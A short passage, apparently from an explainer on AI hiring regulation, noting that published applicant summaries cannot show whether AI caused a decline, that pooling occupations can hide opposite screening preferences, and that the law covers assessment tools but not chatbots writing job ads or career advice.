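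The published summaries include the number of applicants in each group, so someone who compared several years could notice the fall, but couldn't tell whether AI had caused it. Pooling several occupations could also hide opposite preferences in engineering and nursing, as in the earlier screening example. And the law covers tools that assess candidates, not the chatbots that write advertisements, career advice or school texts.
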